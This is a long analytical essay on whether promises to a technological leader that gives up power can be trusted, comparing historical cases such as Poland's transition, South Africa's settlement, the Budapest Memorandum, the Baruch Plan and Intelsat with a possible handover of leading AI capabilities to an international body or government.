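In *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), a study of how Poland, Hungary and the Czech lands dealt with their communist pasts, the political scientist Monika Nalepa explains that the opposition's promise not to expose collaborators was credible because breaking it would have hurt the opposition itself. The secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition, whose leaders did not know who or how many they were, so exposing collaborators might have ruined the leaders' own colleagues. The communists knew roughly what the files contained, so they could judge how much the opposition had to lose.

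Over time, other people came to power. Parties that entered parliament later had fewer informers in their ranks, so the files threatened them less than they threatened their rivals. In May 1992 the lower house ordered the interior minister to identify collaborators among senior officials. His list included President Lech Wałęsa, and parliament dismissed the government within hours of receiving it. A 1997 law required holders of high office to declare whether they had worked for the communist secret services, and barred those who lied. Nalepa argues that such laws sometimes passed while the communists' successors were strong in parliament because the successors expected to lose the next election and preferred passing a mild law then to facing a harsh one later. A later government tried to extend the declarations to hundreds of thousands of people, including journalists and academics, but the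 Constitutional Tribunal struck down much of that law in 2007.

The promise thus held for about three years before a serious attempt to break it, and for eight before a law did so. The punishment that followed was fairly light. Parliament cut the pensions of former security officers in 2009. Prosecutors put General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the last communist ruler, on trial for imposing martial law in 1981, but the court suspended the case because of his health, and he died in 2014 without a verdict. The communists were never excluded from politics. They kept the interior and defence ministries until the middle of 1990, and their successor party won the election of 1993 and the presidency in 1995, a return to power that the Round Table agreement could not have guaranteed.

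An amnesty for a former leader in AI might hold for a similar reason, if several council members had run secret or reckless AI programmes and a full investigation would expose them all. Fear of exposure would not protect a share of revenue or a vote, because cutting those would embarrass nobody. It would also stop protecting the amnesty once governments without such secrets had a majority.

### South Africa: power-sharing, property and amnesty

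South Africa's white minority government was in a strong position when it negotiated its exit, and it got promises of protection against all three harms. Albertus and Menaldo include none of its leaders in their sample of rulers, but they treat the country as a leading example of an elite that wrote much of the deal itself.

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 guarded against exclusion from power by providing for a Government of National Unity until 1999. Any party with 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and smaller parties could claim places in the cabinet, which was supposed to seek consensus. The outgoing National Party won 82 seats in the election of April 1994, so its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela. A sunset clause kept soldiers, police officers and civil servants in their jobs. Provinces could adopt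 their own constitutions, and minorities had vetoes in local government.

The interim constitution also contained 34 principles that the final one had to respect, and a new Constitutional Court decided whether it did. In September 1996 the judges refused to certify the first text, and the elected assembly amended it. The African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's party, complied despite its overwhelming mandate. However, the final constitution did not require parties to share power, and the National Party gave up its guaranteed place in government in mid-1996, after about two years, having found that a seat in the cabinet gave it little influence. It then lost most of its voters, and its successor party dissolved itself in 2005.

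The property clause lasted much longer. Under section 25 of the final constitution, the state may expropriate property only for a public purpose or in the public interest, and must pay just and equitable compensation. Market value is one of several factors in setting the amount, along with how the owner acquired the property and what the state wants it for. Land reform counts as being in the public interest, so the clause always allowed some redistribution. The government planned to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland within five years and fell far short. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the clause to allow expropriation without compensation, but got 204 of the 267 votes it needed. A law that President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025 allows zero compensation in some circumstances but leaves the clause intact.

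South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to people who had committed crimes for a political purpose, provided they disclosed everything. Of roughly 7,100 applicants, 849 received it. Families of murdered activists, including Steve Biko's, challenged the arrangement, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996. Those who got amnesty were safe from prosecution and civil claims in South Africa. Everyone else could in principle still be prosecuted or sued, but prosecutors pursued very few of the cases the commission referred to them.

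An amnesty of this kind is easier to trust than a promised share of future revenue. Once the commission had granted it, the state only had to leave the person alone, and a court could tell at once whether the state had broken its word. The state also got something in exchange, since families learned from the confessions what had happened to their relatives. A treaty on AI could likewise grant an amnesty to laboratories that disclosed their accidents, but there would still have to be a court that the council obeyed.

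White South Africans kept a great deal of power that did not depend on the ANC's goodwill. They owned most of the farmland and industry, held the senior posts in the army and civil service, and could move their money abroad. Bedasso (2014), in *Political transition in a small open economy*, argues that the threat of capital flight made democracy less frightening to the old elite, because a majority that feared losing investment would not tax the elite too heavily. He adds that inequality must be low enough for poor voters to value the extra investment more than the extra redistribution.

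Albertus and Menaldo criticize the outcome in South Africa, which presumably pleased the old elite. They point out that Black South Africans make up 80 per cent of the population and earn on average a sixth of what white citizens earn, and that inequality is higher than at the end of apartheid. Anyone who designs guarantees for a leader in AI should take that criticism seriously. A promise can last because it is fair or because the people it harms cannot undo it, and people who want a handover to share the benefits of AI would presumably want to avoid the second kind.

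### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

De Klerk's government also dismantled South Africa's six nuclear weapons before it left office, without seeking security assurances in return. Ukraine did seek assurances. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, along with missiles and bombers to carry them. Russia and the United States wanted the warheads moved to Russia. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed, in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling, and security assurances. Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994, and the last warheads left in 1996.

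Under the Budapest Memorandum, the three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter. They also promised not to use economic pressure to win advantages from Ukraine, and not to use nuclear weapons against it while it honoured its own commitments. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three powers would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council. If questions arose about these commitments, all four countries would consult.

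No one promised to defend Ukraine, arm it or punish a state that attacked it. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for US commitments to military allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word closer to "guarantees". The promise to go to the Security Council covered only nuclear attacks and threats, and Russia has a veto there. The memorandum therefore added almost no penalty for breaking the promise beyond what Russia would have suffered anyway.

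Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014, a little over 19 years after it signed the memorandum, and supported an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, who was in the city, did not join them. President Vladimir Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

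Critics of the usual lesson say that Ukraine gave up very little. It had custody of the warheads, but the command system and launch codes were in Moscow, so it could not have fired the missiles. To take control, Ukraine would have needed a new command system and a way to maintain warheads whose parts wear out, and it would have had to pay for both while Russia and the West isolated it. But Ukraine also had large missile factories and experienced nuclear engineers, and might eventually have solved the technical problems. It is still disputed how long that would have taken and whether Russia would have allowed it.

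The objection that the warheads were useless to Ukraine matters for whether it should have refused to give them up, since keeping useless warheads would not have prevented the invasion. It does little to show that the promise was reliable, because Russia broke it regardless of what the warheads had been worth. The objection also weakens the comparison with AI, but in a way that makes a handover look worse. A leader in AI can already run its own models and could go on doing so, so it would be giving up something it can use.

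Another difference is that Ukraine's handover did little to strengthen Russia, which already had thousands of warheads. Russia grew stronger for other reasons. In 1994 its army was in disarray and it depended on Western loans, but by 2014 oil and gas had made it much richer. This is the power shift problem, but the handover did not cause the shift, whereas a handover of AI might.

Russia's taking of territory beyond the agreed terms was a form of redistribution, but the harm to Ukraine was far worse than a cut in promised revenue. Ukraine's remaining power lay in its land, its population and a conventional army, which was in poor condition in 2014 but much improved by 2022. Russia evidently underestimated this power and failed to take Kyiv. Western countries sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, though the memorandum did not oblige them to. Russia's misjudgment did not save Ukraine from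 the attack, and it made the war longer and bloodier than Russia had planned.

### Libya

Libya gave up less than Ukraine and received vaguer promises. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Libya had no nuclear weapon and was probably years away from one. Much of its uranium-enrichment equipment, which it had bought from a Pakistani smuggling network, was still in crates.

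Libya benefited quickly. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006, and Western oil companies returned. President George W. Bush said that Libya could regain a secure and respected place among nations. No public treaty committed anyone to help Gaddafi stay in power or to refrain from attacking him.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces moved to crush them. On 17 March the Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians, and two days later France, Britain and the United States began air strikes. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in June. Rebels captured and killed him on 20 October.

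Neighbouring countries and Western governments had urged him to step down and accept asylum. In hindsight he should have, but Albertus and Menaldo argue that refusing was rational, because his opponents had every reason to promise him safety and then prosecute him once he had stepped down. They put the civil war's casualties before his death at 30,000.

Whether the West broke its word depends on what one thinks it had promised. Western governments could say that the bargain of 2003 covered weapons and sanctions, and never gave Gaddafi permission to shoot protesters. A ruler in his place would reasonably have understood it to protect him from attack, since he gave up the weapons programmes to stop being a target. By 2011 Bush and the British prime minister Tony Blair, who had made the deal, had both left office, and France had never been part of it. The understanding lasted a little more than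 seven years, until Western aircraft attacked Gaddafi's army, which could fight rebels but could not defend itself against air strikes.

On 22 March 2011, three days after air strikes on Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's nuclear deal had been a trick to disarm the country before invading it, and that North Korea had been right to build up its own armed forces. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, suggested following the "Libya model" in talks with North Korea. North Korean officials responded so angrily that Trump briefly cancelled his summit with Kim Jong Un.

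These statements are weak evidence that Libya changed North Korea's mind. North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so it had made its choice before Gaddafi fell. Still, his fall gave it a good argument for keeping its weapons, and any state now asked to give up a strategic advantage can use the same argument. Western governments may have had good reasons to intervene, but breaking with Gaddafi may have made it harder for them to strike such bargains with others.

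### The handovers that never happened

These cases are a poor sample because in all of them someone handed over power or weapons. Rulers who did not believe the promises mostly stayed in power, and no table of outgoing rulers shows what would have happened to them if they had left.

Suppose that 100 rulers are offered safe retirement. The real risk of punishment is 10 per cent for 50 of them and 60 per cent for the other 50. They all judge their own risk correctly and accept only if it is no more than 25 per cent, so 50 step down and five of those are punished. A researcher who studied the outcomes would report a risk of 10 per cent, although the risk for all 100 was 35 per cent. If an adviser used the published figure to persuade the remaining 50 to leave, 30 of them would be imprisoned, exiled or killed.

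Bashar al-Assad turned down offers of asylum early in the Syrian uprising, as Gaddafi did in Libya. He then fought a 13-year war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and fled into exile in Moscow in December 2024 as rebels took Damascus. Because he refused the offers, his case doesn't show whether a promise to protect him would have been kept.

The record can also overstate the danger of giving up power in return for promises, because many rulers in Albertus and Menaldo's sample did not choose to leave. Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom soldiers shot after a hasty trial in Romania in December 1989, is one of the 14 who suffered under a democracy without an inherited constitution. He lost power in a revolution and nobody had promised him anything, so his death is weak evidence about what happens to a ruler who makes a deal.

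The two disarmament cases are famous because they ended badly. On the same day as the Ukrainian memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States signed matching ones with Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Russia has not invaded Kazakhstan. Belarus has complained that American sanctions broke the promise not to use economic pressure, and the American embassy in Minsk replied in 2013 that the memorandum was not legally binding. One of the three states that received nearly identical assurances has been invaded. That is a bad rate when a state's survival is at stake, but better than Ukraine alone suggests.

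It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a ruler refused to give up power because he disbelieved the promises made to him. Albertus and Menaldo list several other possible reasons. He may want another year in office even if he expects to be safe afterwards. The first steps towards a transition may encourage the opposition to demand more than he is willing to give. Lower-ranking members of the regime may stage a coup because the arrangements for his retirement don't cover them.

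## What happened when technological leaders shared control or offered to?

Three twentieth-century cases are closer to AI than a ruler's office or a stock of warheads, because they involved technologies that were still improving. During the Second World War, Britain merged its atomic research with the American bomb project. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. In 1964 it founded Intelsat, through which it shared control of the first global communications satellite system with its allies.

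### Britain joins the American bomb project

Britain started the first concerted programme to build an atomic bomb, and in 1941 its physicists were ahead of the Americans. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn, but the British replied slowly and coolly, partly because they thought they had more to teach than to learn. By the end of 1942 the United States was building factories on a scale that Britain, short of money and within range of German bombers, could not match, and American officials had begun to withhold information. Britain had lost much of its bargaining power before the two governments agreed on terms. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period's lessons for AI governance, describes Britain as a junior partner in the merged project.

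Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, signed those terms in Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against others or tell third parties about it unless both agreed. Because the Americans were paying for most of the work, Churchill let Roosevelt decide what Britain would get from the industrial and commercial uses of atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the project.

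Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange everything they knew. For large plants, however, the committee had to approve each exchange, and the agreement allowed only what was necessary or desirable to finish the bomb as early as possible. Once the bomb existed, that reason for telling the British how to run a plant would no longer apply.

Britain therefore needed a promise about what would happen after the war. Churchill obtained one in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They initialled a note saying that full collaboration for "military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged both men that year to tell the world about the bomb in order to reach an international agreement on it, and they rejected this idea in the same note.

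On paper, Britain now had a veto over ending the collaboration. But the note set no penalty for breaking the promise, and hardly anyone knew it existed. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the officials who had to carry out his promise had no authenticated copy. The American copy later turned up in the files of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because a clerk had thought that "Tube Alloys", the code name for the bomb project, had something to do with ships. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for the text. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* enclosed a photograph of it that a trusted officer had flown out. Churchill lost office later that month, in July 1945, so within a year of the promise neither man who made it was in power.

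### How the promise failed

On 16 November 1945 President Harry Truman, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, tried to renew their countries' wartime cooperation on atomic energy by signing a memorandum that called for it to be "full and effective". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, is the main source for the next few months.

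The Americans first drafted an agreement that would have given all three governments the information their programmes needed. Then Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The American members of the committee asked whether it was wise to help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack in any future war. They also objected that the United Nations Charter requires members to register new treaties, and that publishing a new deal with Britain might upset the upcoming UN talks on international control of atomic energy.

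Attlee argued in a telegram to Truman that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to help in restarting it. He added that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium, where they gained, and much less where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him that it meant designs for a plutonium plant, and he had not signed it with that understanding. Attlee asked Canada to support his reading, but King declined, according to State Department correspondence from April 1946.

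Truman's reading had some basis, because the Quebec Agreement promised "full and effective" exchange of information only in research and development, and treated plants separately. But his reading is hard to reconcile with the Hyde Park note, since nobody can collaborate on military uses of atomic energy with basic science alone.

Congress then made the argument irrelevant by passing the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act made it a crime to share data about atomic weapons and the production of their materials, with no exception for allies. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Congress had passed it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement or the Hyde Park note. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the fight over the law as being about whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States, with Britain barely figuring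 in it. News in early 1946 of a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist had also made senators keener on secrecy.

So most of the people who broke the promise did not know it existed. Truman did know about the wartime agreements, and could have told Congress or refused to sign the bill. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that his government had gained immeasurably from the agreement and then failed to keep its word. In *Mr. Lovett's remarks to JCCAE*, a draft statement to the congressional committee on atomic energy, Acheson's successor Lovett was glad that its members now knew about the cooperation with Britain, "as was not formerly the case".

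Congress may not have acted differently even if it had known about the Quebec Agreement. When the committee learned of it in 1947, its leading members were less troubled by the broken promise to Britain than by the clause that required British consent before the United States could use its own bomb. Churchill thought knowing would have made a difference. He told the House of Commons that he had shown McMahon the agreement in Washington on 8 January 1952, and he claimed the senator had said there would have been no McMahon Act if he had seen it earlier (Hansard, 1954). But this was a friendly remark to a visitor, six years after the Act passed.

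A leader that hands over its AI might likewise lose its protection by accident. A parliament or council that had never read the side agreement could cancel it while legislating about something else. In this case, the type shift problem required only that the new government have worse records, though the term usually suggests worse intentions. Publishing the promise and having the legislature ratify it would have reduced that risk, though the Senate might have rejected the clause on consent.

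### What Britain had left

Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split newly available uranium ore equally. Britain had no reactors to use its half, so its ore piled up while the American programme ran short. Arneson writes that the Americans reopened negotiations in November 1947 to get at the British stockpile, secure a satisfactory share of ore from the Belgian Congo, and "tidy up" the wartime agreements.

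The result was an informal understanding, the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be consulted on the use of the bomb and the president's power over Britain's commercial benefits. From then on the United States received most of the ore. In return, the three governments would exchange information in agreed areas, nine at first, as far as their laws permitted. The McMahon Act permitted little, so Britain had traded its best remaining asset for another promise that depended on American law.

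A more ambitious deal was under negotiation in the autumn of 1949. Early in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British atomic programme who had worked on the American bomb, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission in those years, covers the end of the talks under the words "Fuchs and failure".

Meanwhile Britain built its own bomb, using what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. It tested one in October 1952, six years after the McMahon Act, and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the Americans became much more interested in pooling scientific work with their allies. In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial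 progress by itself. Only Britain met the condition. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July and have collaborated on nuclear weapons ever since.

If Britain had trusted the promise and waited, it would not have met the condition in the 1958 law and so would not have qualified for the help. The Americans resumed cooperation because of the power Britain still had and because a shared enemy made the alliance worth more to them.

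This case was easier for Britain in two ways than handing over AI would be for a leader. The recipient was a close ally with no wish to harm it, and a bomb based on 1945 designs was still a formidable weapon in 1952, whereas an AI model seven years out of date would be nearly useless. On the other hand, Britain was not the leader when it signed. In 1951 an MP told the Commons that Britain had handed over "a great national asset for the period of the war" (Hansard, 1951), but by 1943 much of that asset was already out of date, and the Americans could have finished the bomb without it.

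### The offer to give up the atomic monopoly

The UN talks that American officials were anxious to protect concerned a much larger offer. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. A group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run Los Alamos, wrote most of it. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. States would keep only safe activities, such as operating power stations on fuel from the authority.

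In case the authority collapsed, the plan would have its reactors and factories spread over several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if each seized the plants on its own soil. In effect, the plan was meant to let every member, including the former leader, keep some power. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying on openness and cooperation to secure compliance, with no immediate punishment for violators.

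It relied on "denaturing" uranium and plutonium so that nobody could easily use reactor fuel in a weapon, but this turned out not to work. It also did not specify whether the authority would destroy the existing bombs or keep them to police the world.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and rewrote it. His version left most mining and refining to private companies. It called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

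The transfer would take place in stages. The authority would first survey the world's raw materials, above all the Soviet Union's, since the Americans knew little about them. It would take control of mines and plants later. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal that roughly reversed the order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any to destroy. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would monitor compliance. The Security Council would supervise both committees, with the veto intact.

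On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so their abstention was enough to stop it. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the commission dissolved in 1952.

### Why neither promise convinced the other side

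Each plan would have required the other side to start with the step that was hardest to reverse. The Americans wanted the Soviets to reveal where their uranium was, which could not be undone. The Soviets wanted the American bombs eliminated before a working inspection system existed.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, argued at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking it to show both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process after the early stages with little harm to themselves. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 essay that applies the case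 to superintelligent AI, calls the American commitment to disarm a "pinky promise". That fairly describes the last stage, since nothing in the plan would have hurt the United States much if it had never got there.

The Soviet Union also distrusted the recipient. American allies had a majority at the UN, and one Soviet physicist who advised the delegation thought any controlling body would "in reality" probably be American. The Soviets feared that inspectors might pick out targets for a preventive attack, and this fear had some basis. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed by the United States.

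The Americans had their own reasons to doubt a Soviet promise. A ban without inspections would have depended on Stalin's word, in a country closed to foreigners, just after the discovery of Soviet atomic espionage. The American army was much smaller than the Soviet force in Europe, so many officials thought that only the bomb could protect Western Europe. Others hoped the monopoly would strengthen American diplomacy, and no guarantee would have removed that motive.

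Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which was probably the least important point. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all objected that the real sanction against a great power that violated the treaty would be war, and other states could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The same objection applies to a former leader in AI that hopes a council vote will protect it, because even if the vote authorises punishment, somebody must still be able and willing to inflict it.

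Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that many causes were each enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his regime. By the middle of 1946 the US administration had mostly given up hope of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, although Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that rough parity in both atomic and conventional forces might have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

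American officials misjudged both the size of their arsenal and how long their monopoly would last, which made the offer even less serious. A military staff plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Most officials expected the monopoly to last much longer, so they saw little reason to trade it away while it still had value. Governments might misjudge a lead in AI just as badly, since the strongest models are often secret.

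Zaidi and Dafoe draw mixed lessons for AI. A frightening enough technology can turn radical proposals into official policy within months, and even hard-headed officials may support them. But those officials can withdraw their support as soon as the other side asks for a real concession. Confusion, personal ambition and domestic quarrels also tend to shape policy more than strategy does. Truman chose Baruch largely to please Congress, and soon regretted it.

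They also list ways in which AI differs from atomic energy, most of which would make a handover harder. Private companies develop AI, its economic uses are far wider, and inspectors would find it harder to monitor. Perhaps the most important difference for a former leader is that the value of nuclear weapons levels off. A state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more of them, so a modest arsenal might protect it for decades. More AI capability has no obvious point at which it stops helping, so whatever the former leader keeps will probably lose value each year. Other differences would make a handover easier, since the great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than today's do.

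The Baruch Plan is also a poor test of the reverse commitment problem, because the United States expected to dominate the new authority and so did not expect mistreatment from it. The deal failed mainly because the Soviets feared that dominance, and partly because the Americans feared Soviet cheating. A leader in AI would have more to fear from a council with 30 or 100 members and no reliable American majority than the United States had to fear from the authority Baruch proposed.

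The International Atomic Energy Agency, eventually created in 1957, took almost no control from the technological leaders. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the agency can inspect and report but must leave sanctions to the Security Council. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on its board.

### Intelsat, where the leader did share control

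In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system by itself. Instead, the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, and gave it the task of building the system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat to own and manage the system.

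Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends early Intelsat as one model for an international AI project, sets out the voting rules. Votes depended on use, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States was by far the largest user and started with 60.1 per cent. New members could take no more than 17 per cent of the votes between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. (Other histories give the opening share as 61 per cent, which fits better, because 83 per cent of 61 is 50.6.)

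The United States held more than half the votes, so it could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5 per cent. So the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, members settled most questions unanimously.

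The interim agreements required the United States to convene a conference on permanent ones. The conference opened in 1969, the year Intelsat's satellites achieved global coverage, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973.

| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, with a floor of 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
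| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Prohibited | Possible through a set procedure |
| One country, one vote | No | Yes, in an assembly of governments; other bodies kept weighting by share |

In 1973 the other members cut the United States' votes by a third and dismissed its company as manager. Taken alone, those terms resemble what a leader in AI fears, but the Americans had agreed to the renegotiation nine years earlier and expected to lose by it. Forethought describes the commitment to renegotiate as something the United States gave in exchange for quick interim terms that favoured it. Everyone assumed that the American technical lead would shrink and that Europe would bargain from a stronger position later, so the Americans tried to keep the interim period as long as possible. They did lose on one point they had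 wanted to win, a continued ban on regional systems.

The leader kept the most important promise, which it had made to the other members, and they kept theirs. The interim agreements required the permanent ones to protect existing investments, and COMSAT got several years to wind up its role as manager.

The United States accepted this loss because early influence mattered more to it than late influence. The American telephone company AT&T wanted satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. The government wanted satellites in high orbits that stay above one point on the Earth, because they would also reach developing countries and so help it compete with the Soviet Union. Once Intelsat had chosen and launched the American design, votes mattered less to the United States.

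The United States also needed other countries' consent for ground stations on their territory, and radio frequencies depended on an international body in which every country had one vote. A system imposed by one superpower would also have been poor propaganda. The allies had considered threatening to build a rival system but decided they lacked the technology.

Losing votes did not leave the United States dependent on the other members. Its armed forces built their own satellites for classified traffic. It also had rockets that could put communications satellites into those high orbits, which Europe lacked until 1979. France and Germany launched their first regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974. The United States eventually did more to weaken Intelsat than Intelsat did to weaken the United States. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat,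 and in 2001 its members privatised it.

### How long recovery would have taken

These cases differ in how long each leader would have needed to get back what it gave up. Britain needed six years from the McMahon Act to its first test, and another six to regain full cooperation. The United States would have needed much less time if the Baruch Plan had gone ahead and failed, because some of the authority's plants would have stood on American soil and American engineers knew how to build bombs. It could have launched a rival to Intelsat almost at once. A leader that could recover faster had to rely less on the recipient's promise.

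The stakes varied in much the same way. Intelsat handled telephone calls and television, which were worth a lot of money and some prestige, but no member's survival depended on a vote about launch contracts. For Britain the issue was whether it would be a nuclear power in a world where the Soviet Union might soon be one. The Baruch Plan concerned the weapon on which the Americans based their defence of Europe, and they offered to give it up only at the last stage, after the other side had done almost everything the plan required.

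The speed of the shift also mattered. Intelsat's balance of votes and management shifted over 15 years, so the Americans could see the change coming and prepare. The atomic balance between Britain and the United States shifted in about two years while both were busy with a war, and by the time the British wanted firm promises, they had little to offer in return. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have transferred its bombs in a single step, after a long series of smaller ones.

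AI seems closer to the atomic cases in every respect but one. The United States depends on other countries for AI much more than it did for satellites, notably on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Forethought points out that this gives American allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964. It might make a shared project more attractive to Washington than going it alone, but it would also make it easier for the allies to pressure a former leader, because they could keep it from rebuilding by cutting off its chips.

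The Americans also gave up future votes in the satellite bargain for little in return because they expected their lead to fade anyway, and a leader in AI may not expect that. Forethought concedes that a leader which expects its dominance to grow may refuse such a trade. An AI leader might well expect growing dominance if AI helps its owner build better AI, and a clause that cut its votes on a fixed date would then reduce them just when they had become most valuable.

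## What changes when the leader is a company?

A company that hands its AI to its own government keeps much less power than Britain did after the McMahon Act, so it has to rely mainly on the courts. American companies sometimes win lawsuits against their government.

A company's owners, managers and staff may want different things from a handover, but treating the company as a single actor is the simplest way to analyze what a government could take from it.

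### Compensation for a seizure

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. This plainly covers data centres and chips. Weights are a harder case, because the company would still have its own copy if the government made one. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, and a trade secret loses most of its value once others can use it.

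The same case shows why a company should want its protection written into law. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that the agency would keep trade secrets confidential, so the Court held that using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Congress then changed the law, and the Court held that companies submitting data after the change had no claim, because they knew what the agency might do with it. A company that handed over weights under a statute promising secrecy would therefore have a much better case than one that relied on an official's word, but Congress could withdraw the promise for later models.

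A company also usually cannot stop the government from taking its property when a statute authorises it. It has to give up the property and sue for compensation later. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court made him return them, but it did so because Congress had not given him the power to take them.

Compensation is normally what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time, and courts have refused to add anything for the government's own urgent need. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the owner of a tugboat that the government requisitioned during the war could not claim the part of its price that came from wartime government demand. An AI company might face the same argument if much of its value came from military interest in its models.

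Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion, and its current model would earn $30 billion before a better one replaced it. If the government takes over the whole company, the $1 trillion is at least a starting point for the company's compensation claim. If the government copies only the weights, its lawyers will argue for a figure closer to $30 billion. Yet the copy may help the government build the next model, on which most of the other $970 billion depended.

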